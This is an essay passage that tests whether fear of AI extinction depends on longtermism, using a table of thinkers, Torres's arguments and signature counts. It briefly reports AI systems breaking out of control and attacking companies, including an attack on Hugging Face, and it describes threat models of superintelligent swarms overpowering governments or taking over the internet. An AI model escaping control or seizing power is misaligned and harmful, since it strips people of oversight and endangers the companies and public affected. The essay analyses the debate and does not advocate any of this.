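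In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, adds an argument from sovereignty. He thinks swarms of superintelligent systems could overpower governments and their armed forces, so any nation that builds one threatens all the others. A nationalist could accept this argument without caring about foreigners or people in the distant future. Miotti also thinks merely slowing AI development would do nothing to prevent extinction. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a cross-party bill in Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban.

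The religious leaders talk more about control than about extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called it dangerous and immoral to create machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Walter Kim, another evangelical, wants AI to relieve suffering and opposes rushing to build machines that people can't control. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed the 2025 statement. Any beliefs these men hold about humanity's ultimate future presumably come from Christian teaching rather than from Bostrom.

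### Sorting people by belief

The table tests whether fear of AI extinction strictly requires longtermism and whether longtermism is enough to produce that fear. Someone who rejects longtermism but has the fear would disprove the first claim, and a longtermist without the fear would disprove the second. The table includes only people whose views on both subjects are reasonably well documented. It omits Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the politicians because leaving future generations out of a speech doesn't necessarily mean rejecting longtermism.

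| | Worried about AI extinction | Not worried, or unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Ord, MacAskill | Yudkowsky in the late 1990s; perhaps Andreessen and Beff Jezos |
| Not longtermist | Torres, Nanda | Gebru, Thorstad |

Torres attacked longtermism in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021. But in a 2022 *Washington Post* essay, Torres wrote that we should be very concerned that superintelligence could wipe us out, according to Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*.

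Torres has since paid more attention to people who might welcome our replacement. The Center for Genetics and Society summarises Torres's argument that many leaders in Silicon Valley want digital beings to succeed biological humans, which Torres calls "extinctionist". On this view, humanity could end because some people wanted to replace it, as well as because a machine escaped human control. Torres opposes the TESCREAL ideologies partly out of concern for human survival, the reverse of what we would expect if such concern depended strictly on longtermism.

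The top right cell is harder to fill. The young Yudkowsky, who was impatient for superintelligence, cared about the long-term future, but nobody used the word "longtermist" then. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, are the obvious recent candidates. A speaker on the podcast *The Last Invention* traces them and the doomers to the same group of Extropians in the 1980s. Torres also says that both camps have similar visions of a posthuman civilisation in space.

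But people can want speed for reasons unrelated to the far future, as MacAskill warned in 2022. The Bostrom paper that Beff Jezos praised also gives no weight to future generations. Andreessen and Jezos therefore belong in the longtermist row only if Torres has described their hopes correctly.

Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others opposed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training because it concentrated on hypothetical threats and ignored present misuse. Thorstad is sceptical of both longtermism and the case for AI risk.

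Torres and Nanda both fear AI extinction without being longtermists, which is enough to refute the claim that only longtermists have this fear. But longtermists could still be much more likely to have it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 longtermists worry about AI, and so do 90 out of 900 other people. Half of the worried people would not be longtermists, yet longtermists would be nine times as likely to worry. We could find the same examples of all four combinations, longtermist or not and worried or not, even if longtermists were no more likely to worry than anyone else.

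The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are crude evidence of such a tendency. In a count quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, so critics could say that support was strongest where longtermist influence was strongest. However, Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had also signed, which must have made it easier for their staff to do so. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. The surveys of effective altruists are better evidence that longtermism and concern about AI are associated, at least within that movement.

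### Where the newcomers got the idea

Critics can reasonably reply to examples like Nanda and Sanders that people can reject longtermist ethics and still have taken their fear from longtermist writers. Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that members of the TESCREAL movement, such as Bostrom, first developed and popularised the worry that AGI could cause extinction. Torres learned about the subject as a member of that movement, and Nanda was working within effective altruism when he dismissed its longtermist arguments as unnecessary.

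The claim about who popularised the worry is largely correct, although Turing and Wiener warned about machines decades earlier. But people can learn of a danger from someone whose other concerns they don't share. If a conservation officer finds a gas leak while inspecting an old building, the tenants have reason to leave even if they don't care about its architecture. Similarly, Bostrom's readers can separate his argument about machines from his view of the far future.

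Torres sometimes ties concern about AGI too closely to longtermism. In L'ADN's *Non l'IA ne va pas détruire l'humanité*, a French interview, Torres says that Altman has never called himself a longtermist or a singularitarian, but that concern about the arrival of AGI is characteristic of both outlooks. If that concern counts as evidence of longtermism, the critics' claim becomes nearly true by definition, and Torres's own *Washington Post* essay is evidence of longtermism too. Torres has a better reason for suspecting Altman, who once said that uncontrolled AGI could put "galaxies" in danger, which suggests that he fears for more than himself and his family.

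The shared source mainly weakens the warnings as testimony about the danger. Sanders cites Hinton, Beall cites AI researchers and Russell cites the developers. People like Sanders and Beall add almost nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous when they repeat what experts have told them. Their warnings are still useful evidence about values, because they show what people with ordinary political or religious commitments do once they believe the experts.

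Recent events give newcomers another source of concern. Soares told Exame that he used to have to argue in theory that AIs might escape control, but can now point to systems that have broken out and attacked companies. People can learn about the attack on Hugging Face without reading a longtermist book. But Amodei says that attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, and the future swarm he describes would take over the internet, not kill everyone. To conclude that AI could cause extinction, people still have to rely on the arguments about power-seeking that Bostrom popularised and Thorstad disputes, or on a more direct route such as the viruses Hinton mentions.
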